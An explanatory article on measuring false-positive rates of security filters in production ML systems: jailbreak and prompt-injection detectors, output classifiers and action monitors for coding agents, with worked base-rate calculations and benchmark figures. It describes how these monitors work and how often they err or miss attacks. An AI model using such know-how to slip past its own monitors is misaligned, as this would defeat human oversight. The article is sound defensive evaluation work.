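# Measuring the false-positive rate of security filters in production machine learning systems

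## What a false alarm is and how it is counted

A security filter scores the text, images or actions passing through a machine learning system and flags those that look like an attack or attempted misuse. Companies put filters around chatbots, coding agents and image classifiers because training alone does not protect a model from manipulation. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in a web page or email that the model later processes. Someone can also make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice.

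A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when a filter flags a legitimate item. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate items that the filter flags. This rate is hard to establish in a running product because the operator has no list of which items were legitimate, and attacks are usually so rare that a small change in the FPR determines whether most alarms are true or false. Developers also publish quite different quantities under the name "false-positive rate".

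### Where a filter sits

The simplest place to put a filter is in front of the model, where it checks what the user types. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection on harmless prompts that touch on security. In one, a user wanted help with a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) for a legal research tool, and wanted it to resist hijacking. A simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged this request, scoring it 0.85 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (an attack).

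Filters also screen retrieved documents, web pages and the results that tools return to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software such as a mail client or a bank's interface. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks with no attacker present, so every result was legitimate. In one banking task, the tool for changing a password returned "Password updated." PIGuard, an openly available detector, scored this message 1.00. An agent whose filter drops flagged results would have failed that task.

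A third position is the model's output, where a filter scores the answer before the user receives it. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners should never be mixed. The model answers correctly and names the toxic gas that would form, but a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons flags the answer.

When the system is an agent, a filter can also check the actions it proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's shell commands, web requests and similar steps, instead of asking the user to approve each one. By default, it treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. If a developer tells the agent to copy a file to the company's own cloud storage, the classifier may therefore block the copy until someone lists that storage in the settings.

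One product may use filters at several of these positions, and a flag can have a different effect at each. In auto mode, a probe screens tool results and only adds a warning for the agent when it flags one. A separate classifier screens actions, and when it flags one it blocks the action and returns a denial. Either flag counts as a false alarm if the item was legitimate, regardless of what the system does next.

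### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most filters return a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the filter flags. Some return only a verdict, as Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B did in Shire and Kim's tests, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. When a filter returns a score, its FPR applies only at a particular threshold. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's earlier PromptGuard at its default threshold of 0.5 and measured an FPR of 2.9%, with 22.8% of attacks flagged. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the FPR to about 1% and the share of attacks flagged to 12.8%. They doubted that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

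An attack that the filter flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it lets through is a false negative (FN), or miss. A legitimate item that the filter flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it lets through is a true negative (TN). The usual rates are all ratios of these four counts, and people confuse them mostly because they mistake which counts belong in the denominator.

| Measure | Ratio | Meaning |
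|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of legitimate items that the filter flags |
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks that the filter flags |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks that the filter passes; one minus the detection rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are attacks |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all items | Share of all traffic that the filter flags |
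| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all items | Share of all traffic that consists of attacks |

What counts as an attack depends on the filter's purpose. Jacob and colleagues call a query benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is toxic or otherwise breaks the provider's rules. By that definition, an injection filter that flags an abusive message has raised a false alarm, though a general misuse filter may be correct to flag the same message. Failed attacks are also hard to classify. If a web page contains planted instructions and the agent ignores them, one could count the session as attacked or as unharmed. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score failed attacks separately at test time, so readers can at least see the choice.

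### What the flag rate reveals

An operator can always count flags. Counting false alarms requires a judgement on the flagged items, so it is worth knowing how far the flag rate will go by itself. Flags come from two sources: attacks, which make up the base rate, and legitimate items, which make up the rest. Hence

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

Subtracting the FPR from both sides gives

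flag rate − FPR = base rate × (detection rate − FPR).

The flag rate and the FPR never differ by more than the base rate, however good or bad the filter is. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, they are within 0.01 percentage points of each other. If the filter flags a larger share of attacks than of legitimate items, the flag rate is an upper bound on the FPR for the same traffic.

A gap of 0.01 percentage points between the flag rate and the FPR matters more when the FPR is low. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter detects 95% of the attacks. If the FPR is 1%, the flag rate is 1.0094%, which is higher than the FPR by less than one part in a hundred. If the FPR is 0.05%, the flag rate is 0.0595%, about a fifth too high but still good enough for many purposes. If the FPR is 0.01%, equal to the base rate, the flag rate is nearly double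 the FPR. Below that point, most flags come from attacks, and the flag rate is a poor estimate of the FPR.

When attacks are rare, the flag rate approximates the false-positive rate (FPR) well if the FPR is several times the base rate of attacks. It is still of the right order of magnitude as long as the FPR is not much smaller than the base rate. The operator has to know roughly how rare attacks are before using the flag rate as an estimate of the FPR.

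### The base-rate fallacy

The same quantities give the precision, by way of Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of a flag given an attack into the probability of an attack given a flag. Flagged attacks make up a share of all traffic equal to base rate × detection rate, and flags of every sort make up the flag rate. Dividing one by the other,

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR).

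For the service with 1,000,000 requests and 100 attacks a day, the numbers come out as follows.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Attacks flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 1.0094% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 0.1095% | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 0.0595% | 16.0% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 0.0195% | 48.7% |

If 100 of about a million daily requests are attacks, a filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests will be right in fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.05% still leaves about 500 false alarms a day against 95 true ones. Improving detection helps little, since catching all 100 attacks at a 1% FPR would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. True alarms outnumber false ones only when the FPR is below roughly the base rate times the detection rate, here about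 one in 10,500.

People who hear of a 95% detection rate and a 1% FPR tend to expect most alarms to be true, because they overlook how rare attacks are. This is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied it to the older practice of searching computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and developed the argument in a 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Both open with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the healthy far outnumber all the sick.

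Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. The base rate, the share of records that belong to an intrusion, is therefore 2 in 100,000. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real with perfect detection, and 58% with 70% detection. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson called this share of real alarms the "Bayesian detection rate", which is the same as precision, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than the detection rate does. The articles state that the inputs are assumptions. The argument holds even if they are considerably wrong, since an installation with ten times as many intrusions would still have a very low base rate.

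Even in this literature, "false alarm rate" can mean two different things. Axelsson defines it as the probability of an alarm when no intrusion has occurred, which is the FPR, but soon afterwards writes of "a 50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms. That 50% is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus the precision. In the service above, the FPR is 1% but more than 99% of alarms are false, so confusing the two quantities produces an error of about a factor of a hundred.

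The precision of language-model filters also falls sharply when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a common summary of precision and detection rate, on their main test set. They calculated that its precision would be 0.893 with 90 legitimate items for every 10 attacks, and 0.070 with 999 legitimate items for every attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions with a defence that stops 90% of attacks and intervenes in 1% of legitimate interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and 8.3% if one in a thousand is.

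This is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then recalculated the precision of one of their own detectors for a 2% attack rate. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen negative 88% of the time, but its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

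Precision is therefore a poor way to describe a filter. If attackers sent 10,000 of a service's 1,000,000 requests instead of 100, the precision at a 1% FPR would rise from 0.9% to 49% with no change to the filter. The FPR and the detection rate would stay the same, provided that the attacks and the legitimate items kept the same character, and anyone who knows both rates can calculate the precision for any plausible base rate. Since base rates are rarely known accurately, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a range of them.

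The false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the character of the legitimate traffic. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of harmless but suspicious-looking sessions among the negatives. The same detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 because its FPR changed with that share.

### The unit of count

Every rate above is a share of items, and an item can be a request, a conversation, a tool call, an agent's session or a user. The choice of item can change the result a great deal. Axelsson's calculation, for example, groups the 1,000,000 log records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 100,000 yields one false alarm a day. The same FPR applied to single records would yield ten.

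When a unit contains many smaller ones, as a session does, the natural definition is to count it as flagged if the filter flagged anything in it. The FPR per session is then the share of legitimate sessions with at least one flag. AlignmentCheck, an action monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, follows this rule and flags an entire record if it flags any step. Longer sessions give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm, so the FPR per session rises with session length.

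If errors were independent, a filter with FPR p would raise at least one false alarm in a session of n legitimate calls with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Anthropic reports an FPR of 0.4% per tool call for auto mode. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 4% over 10 calls, 33% over 100 and 87% over 500. The same formula applies to a user's requests over time. At an FPR of 0.05% per request, someone who sends 600 legitimate requests in a month would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

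The count n should include only what the filter scores. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, so in a session with 100 tool calls, far fewer than 100 may be calls that could be falsely denied.

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that false alarms are independent. Even without that assumption, a rate of 0.4% per call means an average of 0.4 false alarms per session of 100 scored calls. The share of sessions with at least one false alarm could range from 0.4%, if the filter flagged every call in a few sessions and none elsewhere, to 40%, if no session had more than one. The 33% estimate is near the top of that range, and clustering makes the true share lower.

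False alarms are likely to cluster. If a filter always gives the same input the same score and flags a routine confirmation message once, it will flag that message every time the tool returns it. A developer who works daily with storage outside the trusted repository will meet the same block repeatedly until the settings change. Some filters score each step together with the session's history, so a suspicious-looking passage near the start can affect every later verdict. Retries also add to the count, because an agent looks for another route after a denial, and the filter may flag that one too. Auto mode limits such runs by falling back on the human user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

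Liu reports false alarms both by tool result and by task for the same 339 legitimate tool results, which came from 97 tasks, an average of about three and a half results per task. Three of the detectors had nearly the same false-positive rate per result but disturbed quite different shares of tasks.

| Detector | Flagged tool results | Tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |
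| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

If false alarms were independent and every task had the average number of results, these rates would produce at least one false alarm in about 70% to 74% of tasks. Variation in task length lowers that expectation somewhat, but it cannot explain the differences between the three detectors because the lengths are the same for all of them. Prompt Guard 1 has the highest rate per result but the lowest per task because its false alarms are more concentrated in the same tasks. The per-task rate cannot be calculated from the per-result rate alone, so an operator who cares about interrupted tasks has to count them directly.

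Per-session figures from real deployments are scarce. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer report on Anthropic's product site, that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode, according to the team's own analysis. This does not show that the filter does better in practice than the calculated 33%, because the 10% includes correct denials and the report does not separate them from mistaken ones. The report also gives no typical session length, and independent errors at 0.4% per call would produce 10% in sessions of only about 26 scored calls.

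Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) repeats the Gusto figure and calls it evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". A count of sessions with denials cannot establish that on its own, because the figure would still be 10% if every denial had been a mistake. The figure does show that at most about a tenth of those sessions contained a false denial.

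### Three measures under one name

Published "false-positive" figures are usually one of three things. Some are FPRs in the strict sense, such as the 0.4% for auto mode, which Anthropic defines as the fraction of benign actions that the classifier blocks. Others are flag rates, the share of all traffic that a filter flags, including any attacks it rightly catches. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, reports that its system would refuse 0.05% of production queries. The third kind is an increase in the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the previous generation of these filters, reports that they raised the rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations, compared with the model alone.

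Measuring a filter by how much it increases refusals over the model's own can hide false alarms. For example, a model alone might decline 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations. If a filter flags ten, including six of those 20, its FPR is 1%, but refusals rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The increase may be the more useful number for someone deciding whether to switch the filter on, since it counts the users who would notice a change. However, it understates how often the filter errs, and it would differ with a stronger or more permissive model behind the same filter. On live traffic, the increase can also overstate false alarms, because it includes attacks that the model would have answered and the filter correctly stopped. The increase can therefore be above or below the FPR, whereas the flag rate of any filter that works better than chance is always above it.

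Even a strict FPR applies only to the kind of legitimate item it was measured on. Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless items in its ordinary test set, but 31% of harmless prompts that they had picked from public collections because they were about security. Both figures are correct, but Shire and Kim warn that the higher one comes from a stress test and is not an estimate of how often a deployed filter would flag ordinary traffic.

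The 0.38% and 0.05% figures differ in unit as well as measure. The first is an increase per conversation and the second is a flag rate per query, so they don't show that the newer filters disturb users less than a seventh as often. If each conversation had ten queries and refusals were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.5% per conversation, which is higher than 0.38%. The actual conversion depends on how long conversations are and how strongly refusals cluster, and neither can be determined from the two percentages.

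## Testing a filter on harmless examples before release

Before releasing a filter, a developer can estimate its false-positive rate (FPR) on a benign test set, a collection of examples that someone has judged or assumed to be harmless. The developer runs the filter on every example at the threshold planned for release, then divides the number of flagged examples by the total. The test set doesn't need to include attacks, because the FPR is calculated only from legitimate items.

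The examples should reach the filter in the same form as in the product. A filter on user input can score prompts directly, but a filter on output needs answers to score. The Sing Team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had the guarded model write fresh answers to test SingProbe. SingProbe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives separate false-positive rates for prompts and answers. SingProbe scores an answer by its highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word), so one suspicious phrase is enough to flag a long answer.

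A developer who saves the filter's scores as well as its verdicts can recompute the FPR at another threshold without rerunning the filter. Reading the flagged examples is also worthwhile because some may actually be harmful, and at a low FPR there are few to read.

### Ordinary tasks

The easiest benign test sets to obtain are public collections of exercises and questions unrelated to security. Researchers compiled most of them to train or evaluate language models, so they contain few prompts that a filter might mistake for an attack.

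The Sing Team compared its own filter with other guard models on five such collections: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school-level word problems), MBPP (short Python exercises), OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and databricks-dolly-15k (instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks). The full published collections range from about 1,000 items (MBPP) to about 15,000 (dolly). The table covers some of the filters and gives the share of prompts each one flagged.

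| Filter | MATH, GSM8K and MBPP | dolly | OpenBookQA | Average of the five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| SingProbe (on Ling-3.0-flash) | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| WildGuard | 0.00% | 0.57% | 1.02% | 0.32% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 0.00% | 0.37% | 2.86% | 0.65% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, loose | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict | 0.00% | 0.76% | 0.32% | 0.22% |

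The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model, which can label a prompt safe, unsafe or "controversial". The strict setting counts controversial prompts as flagged, which multiplies the average by about five.

The averages depend heavily on which collections the testers included. None of these filters flagged any mathematics or programming prompts, so three of the five sets contribute only zeros. Adding a set of algebra problems would lower every average without improving any filter. Granite Guardian's 0.65% average comes mostly from the science questions, and its 2.86% rate on those questions would be more useful to the operator of a science tutor.

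The Sing Team also warns that nobody has fully audited these collections for harmful content. A few of the flagged prompts may deserve their flags, so the team calls its figures "apparent" FPRs that may slightly overstate the true ones. The effect follows the same formula as the flag rate on live traffic. If a share m of the supposedly harmless examples is really harmful, then

apparent FPR = (1 − m) × FPR + m × detection rate.

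Suppose that a filter has a true FPR of 0.05% and detects 90% of harmful prompts, and that one in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless test examples is in fact harmful. The apparent FPR is then 0.14%, nearly three times the true rate. Detecting more of the hidden harmful prompts would raise the apparent FPR further. The difference between 0.06% for Llama Guard and 0.08% for SingProbe is therefore too small to rank them. If the test covered all of dolly, 0.25% would be fewer than 40 prompts, which one person could check in an hour.

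Ordinary tasks can reveal gross defects in a filter, since one that flags 3% of arithmetic problems is unfit for release. A false-positive rate near zero on these tasks is weaker evidence that the filter is fit for release. A hospital cannot use it to estimate how often the filter will stop a nurse who asks about overdoses, because arithmetic and Python exercises contain no such questions.

### Recorded conversations

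Real users ask about overdoses, paste in half a contract, switch languages and return to a subject ten messages later. WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, captures some of this. They offered free access to ChatGPT and collected about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them. The mix of topics therefore reflects what those people wanted, unlike the mix in a set of exercises. But the conversations all come from one free public chatbot, so a filter's false-positive rate on WildChat can differ from its rate on the traffic of a bank or a coding service.

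Some of WildChat's users were also trying to obtain harmful material. A tester who treats every conversation as legitimate therefore overestimates the FPR, possibly by much more than on a set of mathematics problems. The usual remedy is to remove suspicious conversations first. *TRACE*, a benchmark for guard models (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a random 1% of the prompts that WildChat's creators had labelled safe. Three language models then labelled each prompt again, and the majority label was kept. Together with prompts from a collection of attacks, this gave 1,993 prompts, of which 43%, or roughly 860, were labelled "safe".

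Cleaning the data in this way can introduce the opposite error, an FPR that is too low. WildChat's labels come from automated moderation tools, which make many of the same mistakes as the filters under test. If a moderation tool wrongly marks the nurse's question as unsafe, cleaning removes the question from the benign set, so the test doesn't count a false positive for a filter that would also have flagged it. A developer can run the filter on both the original and the cleaned data and treat the two FPRs as rough upper and lower estimates.

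### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

Difficult cases are rare even in recorded conversations, so researchers also write harmless examples that share vocabulary or subject matter with attacks.

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts written by hand, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It was designed to find models that refuse too much, but it works equally well on filters. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts, because language models wrote most of it. They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still sound alarming, and other models removed any that seemed harmful. Its hard subset has roughly 1,000 prompts selected because several large models had refused them, so any refusal or flag rate on that subset will be high by construction.

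NotInject tests prompt injection detectors on 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of injections, such as "ignore". If a detector flags more of the prompts as the number of these words rises, it is reacting to vocabulary. Output filters need different harmless examples, such as polite refusals to answer harmful questions. SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's own benchmark, has 210 manually checked samples, which include both such refusals and harmless answers that start the same way as harmful ones.

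Testers can also build lookalikes in pairs. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and matched each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with a request for one on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades. Besides testing jailbreaks, they ran six filters on these plain prompts.

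| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% |
| o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter | 14% | 99% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Most of the wrongly flagged prompts concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Xin and colleagues attribute many of these errors to terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" in historical or medical questions.

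Llama Guard's 6% is about a hundred times its average of 0.06% on the Sing Team's five sets. The more obvious cause is the difference in prompts, though the two tests may also have used different versions of the filter. Stress-test figures like the 6% are useful for comparing filters on the same difficult material and for finding the topics on which a filter fails, but they don't estimate how many users will be blocked.

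InjecGuard and PromptGuard are the two injection detectors in this test. A plain harmful request contains no injection, so InjecGuard's failure to flag half of them is not a defect. PromptGuard's 100% flag rate is more serious, because a filter that flags everything provides no information. Yet Jacob and colleagues had measured an FPR of only 2.9% for PromptGuard on their own data. PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and it may label a typed request an "injection" merely because it is an instruction. If so, a tester who counts either label as a flag would find that PromptGuard flags almost every request.

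Current injection detectors still raise many false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. In 2026, Shire and Kim found a false-positive rate of 31% on harmless prompts about security. An average over ordinary prompts would have hidden this problem.

### Domain mismatch

A filter can also fail on items that look nothing like an attack, because their format is unlike anything in its training data. This problem is called domain mismatch. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives a clear example. It describes a system of the same name that checks every action an AI agent proposes before it runs. The system applies fixed rules first, then pattern rules together with a small text classifier, and finally a separate language model for cases that remain doubtful.

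Fokou sent 50 legitimate actions through these checks, including reading and writing files, installing software packages and sending email. With every check switched on, the system blocked 18 of the 50, or 36%. The text classifier accounted for 14 of those blocks. It had learned to recognise prompt injections from examples of their text, but its input here was structured records of actions, such as writing a file or making a web request. It labelled all 14 as injections with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the threshold above 0.85 would not have prevented these blocks.

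In the default configuration, seven types of action skip the classifier and go to the language model instead. With this setup, the system blocked none of the 50 actions. Detection fell only slightly, from all 280 attacks when the classifier checked every action to 277 by default.

The default configuration's result of zero false alarms may understate its true false-positive rate (FPR). A language model caused the other four false alarms in the stricter configuration, although it examines those commands in the same way in both configurations. Fokou attributes the difference to variation in the model's answers from run to run, so repeating the default test might have produced several false alarms too. A filter whose verdicts vary needs to be run on each example more than once. Both configurations were also tested on the same 50 actions, and a new set would test the repair more fairly. Even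 if the verdicts were stable, zero false alarms in 50 trials would be compatible with a true FPR of several per cent.

Prompt-injection detectors show a similar gap. InjecGuard, since renamed PIGuard, flagged 6% of the harmless prompts that Xin and colleagues typed in, but 29.5% of the legitimate tool results in Liu's test. Format may not explain the whole gap, because the examples also differ in other ways and the two tests may have used different versions of the detector. A developer who plans to screen tool results still has to test on tool results, because a set of typed questions would not include a message such as "Password updated."

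### An independent stress test of auto mode

Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-positive rate of Claude Code's auto mode on data from the right domain: 10,000 tool calls that its employees had made in real work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then independently tested the same system in situations where the user's goal was clear but the limits of the permission were not.

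The AmPermBench benchmark has 128 prompts covering four routine jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The prompts vary in how precisely the user names the target, how much an error could affect and how risky the setting is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the benchmark paper, reports that auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (a false-positive rate of 19.8%) and let through 115 of 142 unacceptable ones (a miss rate of 81.0%).

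BestHub reports further FPRs for parts of the data, and the numbers of actions behind them follow by arithmetic.

| Acceptable actions | Blocked | Total | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 111 | 19.8% |
| Those that reached the classifier | 22 | 69 | 31.9% |
| Low-risk settings | 6 | 65 | 9.2% |
| High-risk settings | 16 | 46 | 34.8% |

The other 42 acceptable actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Including them lowers the FPR from 31.9% to 19.8%. Anthropic does not state whether its 10,000 calls include such actions, so its 0.4% could be comparable with either figure.

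False-positive rates of 19.8% and 0.4% can both be correct, even though one is about fifty times the other. Suppose that 2% of the legitimate actions in ordinary work are as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and that auto mode blocks 19.8% of them. If it blocked none of the remaining 98%, its overall FPR would be 0.4%. Developers mostly run tests and builds, which raise few questions of permission. Ji and colleagues left such commands out because they wanted to test actions where permission is unclear.

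People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm at the boundary. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, and gives the example that "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. Branch cleanup is one of the four jobs in AmPermBench. According to BestHub, another Claude model labelled which actions were acceptable, and people checked the labels. A judge who applied Anthropic's strict standard for permission might have called some of the 22 blocks correct. Anthropic, for its part, does not explain how it established which of its employees' calls were benign.

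The stress test is probably the better guide for someone whose agent often restarts shared services on vague instructions. But it dates from April 2026, and later versions of auto mode may behave differently.

### Sources of error

An unrepresentative mix of examples probably distorts more published rates than any other fault. If a filter has an FPR of 0.06% on ordinary requests and 6% on lookalikes, its overall FPR will be about 0.12% on a service where lookalikes make up 1% of legitimate traffic, and about 0.36% where they make up 5%. Developers can report a separate FPR for each kind of example so that each operator can weight the rates by an estimate of its own traffic. Operators cannot do this with a single average over whatever collections were available.

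Mislabelled examples matter most in small sets of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. Xin and colleagues label a request for instructions on remotely accessing a cash machine as harmless, but a bank might label it harmful. With 417 prompts, relabelling one false positive as harmful lowers the FPR by about a quarter of a percentage point, so relabelling ten would take Llama Guard's rate from 6% to under 4%.

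A filter looks better than it is when its test examples overlap with its training data. XSTest and WildChat have been public for years, and a filter's developer may have trained on them or on data derived from them. The team that made NotInject also designed InjecGuard to avoid false alarms on the kind of trigger words NotInject contains, so a good result for InjecGuard on NotInject would be weak evidence about other harmless text. The Sing Team trained SingProbe on synthetic examples and public datasets, using only the official training portions of the public datasets. This excludes the public test questions, but the training questions still come from the same sources and have much the same style. A private test set written after training has finished avoids the problem, at least until its results begin to guide changes to the filter.

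Most benign test sets also consist of single short prompts, even when the product handles sessions that last for hours. Because the FPR per session rises with session length, these sets can make a filter look less disruptive than it is. Missing context can have the opposite effect and make a filter look more disruptive than it is. The language model in Parallax receives each action without the conversation that led to it, and Fokou attributes its four false alarms partly to commands that the model could not interpret without that conversation. A developer can test for both effects by replaying complete, legitimate sessions and counting those with at least one flag.

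## Measuring on live traffic without blocking anyone

Even a careful test set only approximates what users will send. Once a product is running, its operator can score real requests by replaying recorded traffic, running the filter in shadow deployment, switching it on in log-only mode, or enforcing it for a small random group. Only the last method, randomised enforcement, blocks anyone, and it blocks a few people to find out how being blocked affects them.

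| Method | What the operator records | What users notice | Added delay | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Scores on stored conversations | Nothing | None | Reactions to a block; traffic newer than the recording |
| Shadow deployment | Scores on copies of current requests | Nothing | None, if the filter has its own hardware | Reactions to a block |
| Log-only mode | Scores and matches from the filter in its final position | Nothing, or a warning | Usually the filter's running time | Reactions to a block |
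| Randomised enforcement | Scores for everyone, and what people do after a flag | Blocks, for a small share of users | The filter's running time | How attackers behave once the filter covers everyone |

All four methods initially give a flag rate, which for any useful filter is an upper bound on the false-positive rate (FPR). To estimate the FPR itself, someone has to judge the flagged items.

### Replaying recorded traffic

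For a replay, the operator draws a random sample of stored conversations and passes each one through the filter as the filter would have received it at the time. The operator records the score, the filter version and the point where the score first crossed the threshold. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the operator can test even a very slow filter and can run two versions on the same conversations.

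Datadog, which sells monitoring software, does this with a filter for its own AI agents. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, describes how engineers run each new version on simulated attacks and anonymised records of internal agent sessions, then inspect the verdicts that changed. In one false alarm, a request for help with mathematics led the model to include a block of Python code in its explanation, which the filter classified as attempted code injection. The engineers removed the error by adjusting the classifier's weighting, without lowering detection on their data. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no false-positive rates.

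Anthropic tested the first generation of its jailbreak filters on recorded traffic. The sample, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The filters guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and screened only for help with chemical weapons. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19 refused conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, the increase was not statistically significant.

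Two related systems had much higher rates. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic built for invited testers and tuned to stop attacks, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had an FPR of about 1.74%. A replay takes some computing time, but it lets a developer discover a 44% rate before release, rather than after nearly half of all requests have failed.

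Test sets also rarely match the input and answer lengths of recorded traffic. In a random sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. A filter tested only on one-line questions may behave quite differently on inputs of that size.

A recording can become outdated. It contains the answers of whichever model was running at the time. If the product has since moved to another model, the operator has to generate new answers for an output filter to score, and the user's next message then replies to an answer that is no longer in the conversation. The recording also contains nothing from customers who arrived after it was made.

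### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment avoids the problem of old data by scoring traffic as it arrives. The serving system puts a copy of each request in a queue and answers the user without waiting for the filter. A separate process runs the filter on the copy and stores the score. The filter can therefore be slow or crash without the user noticing, provided that it doesn't share hardware with the product.

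Cloud providers sell this arrangement for whole models. *Shadow tests*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that only the production model's responses return to the calling application, and that the operator can log or discard the shadow model's. AWS's *Create a shadow test* adds that the production model handles every request, while the operator decides what percentage to copy to the shadow model.

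A text filter fits this scheme easily, though an output filter also needs a copy of the finished answer. A probe is harder to fit because it reads the guarded model's internal activations, which a copy of the text does not contain. The operator has to run the probe inside the serving system or run the model a second time.

Copying every request can be expensive, so operators often sample. *Shadow experiments*, a guide from the cloud provider Together AI, describes uniform sampling, which copies a fixed share of requests, and adaptive sampling, which aims for a set number of requests per second. Adaptive sampling keeps the load steady but over-represents quiet hours. Suppose a service receives 9,000 legitimate requests by day with an FPR of 0.1%, and 1,000 by night with an FPR of 0.5%. The overall FPR is 0.14%, but sampling 500 requests from each period would give an estimate of 0.3% unless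 the operator weights each request by the inverse of its chance of selection.

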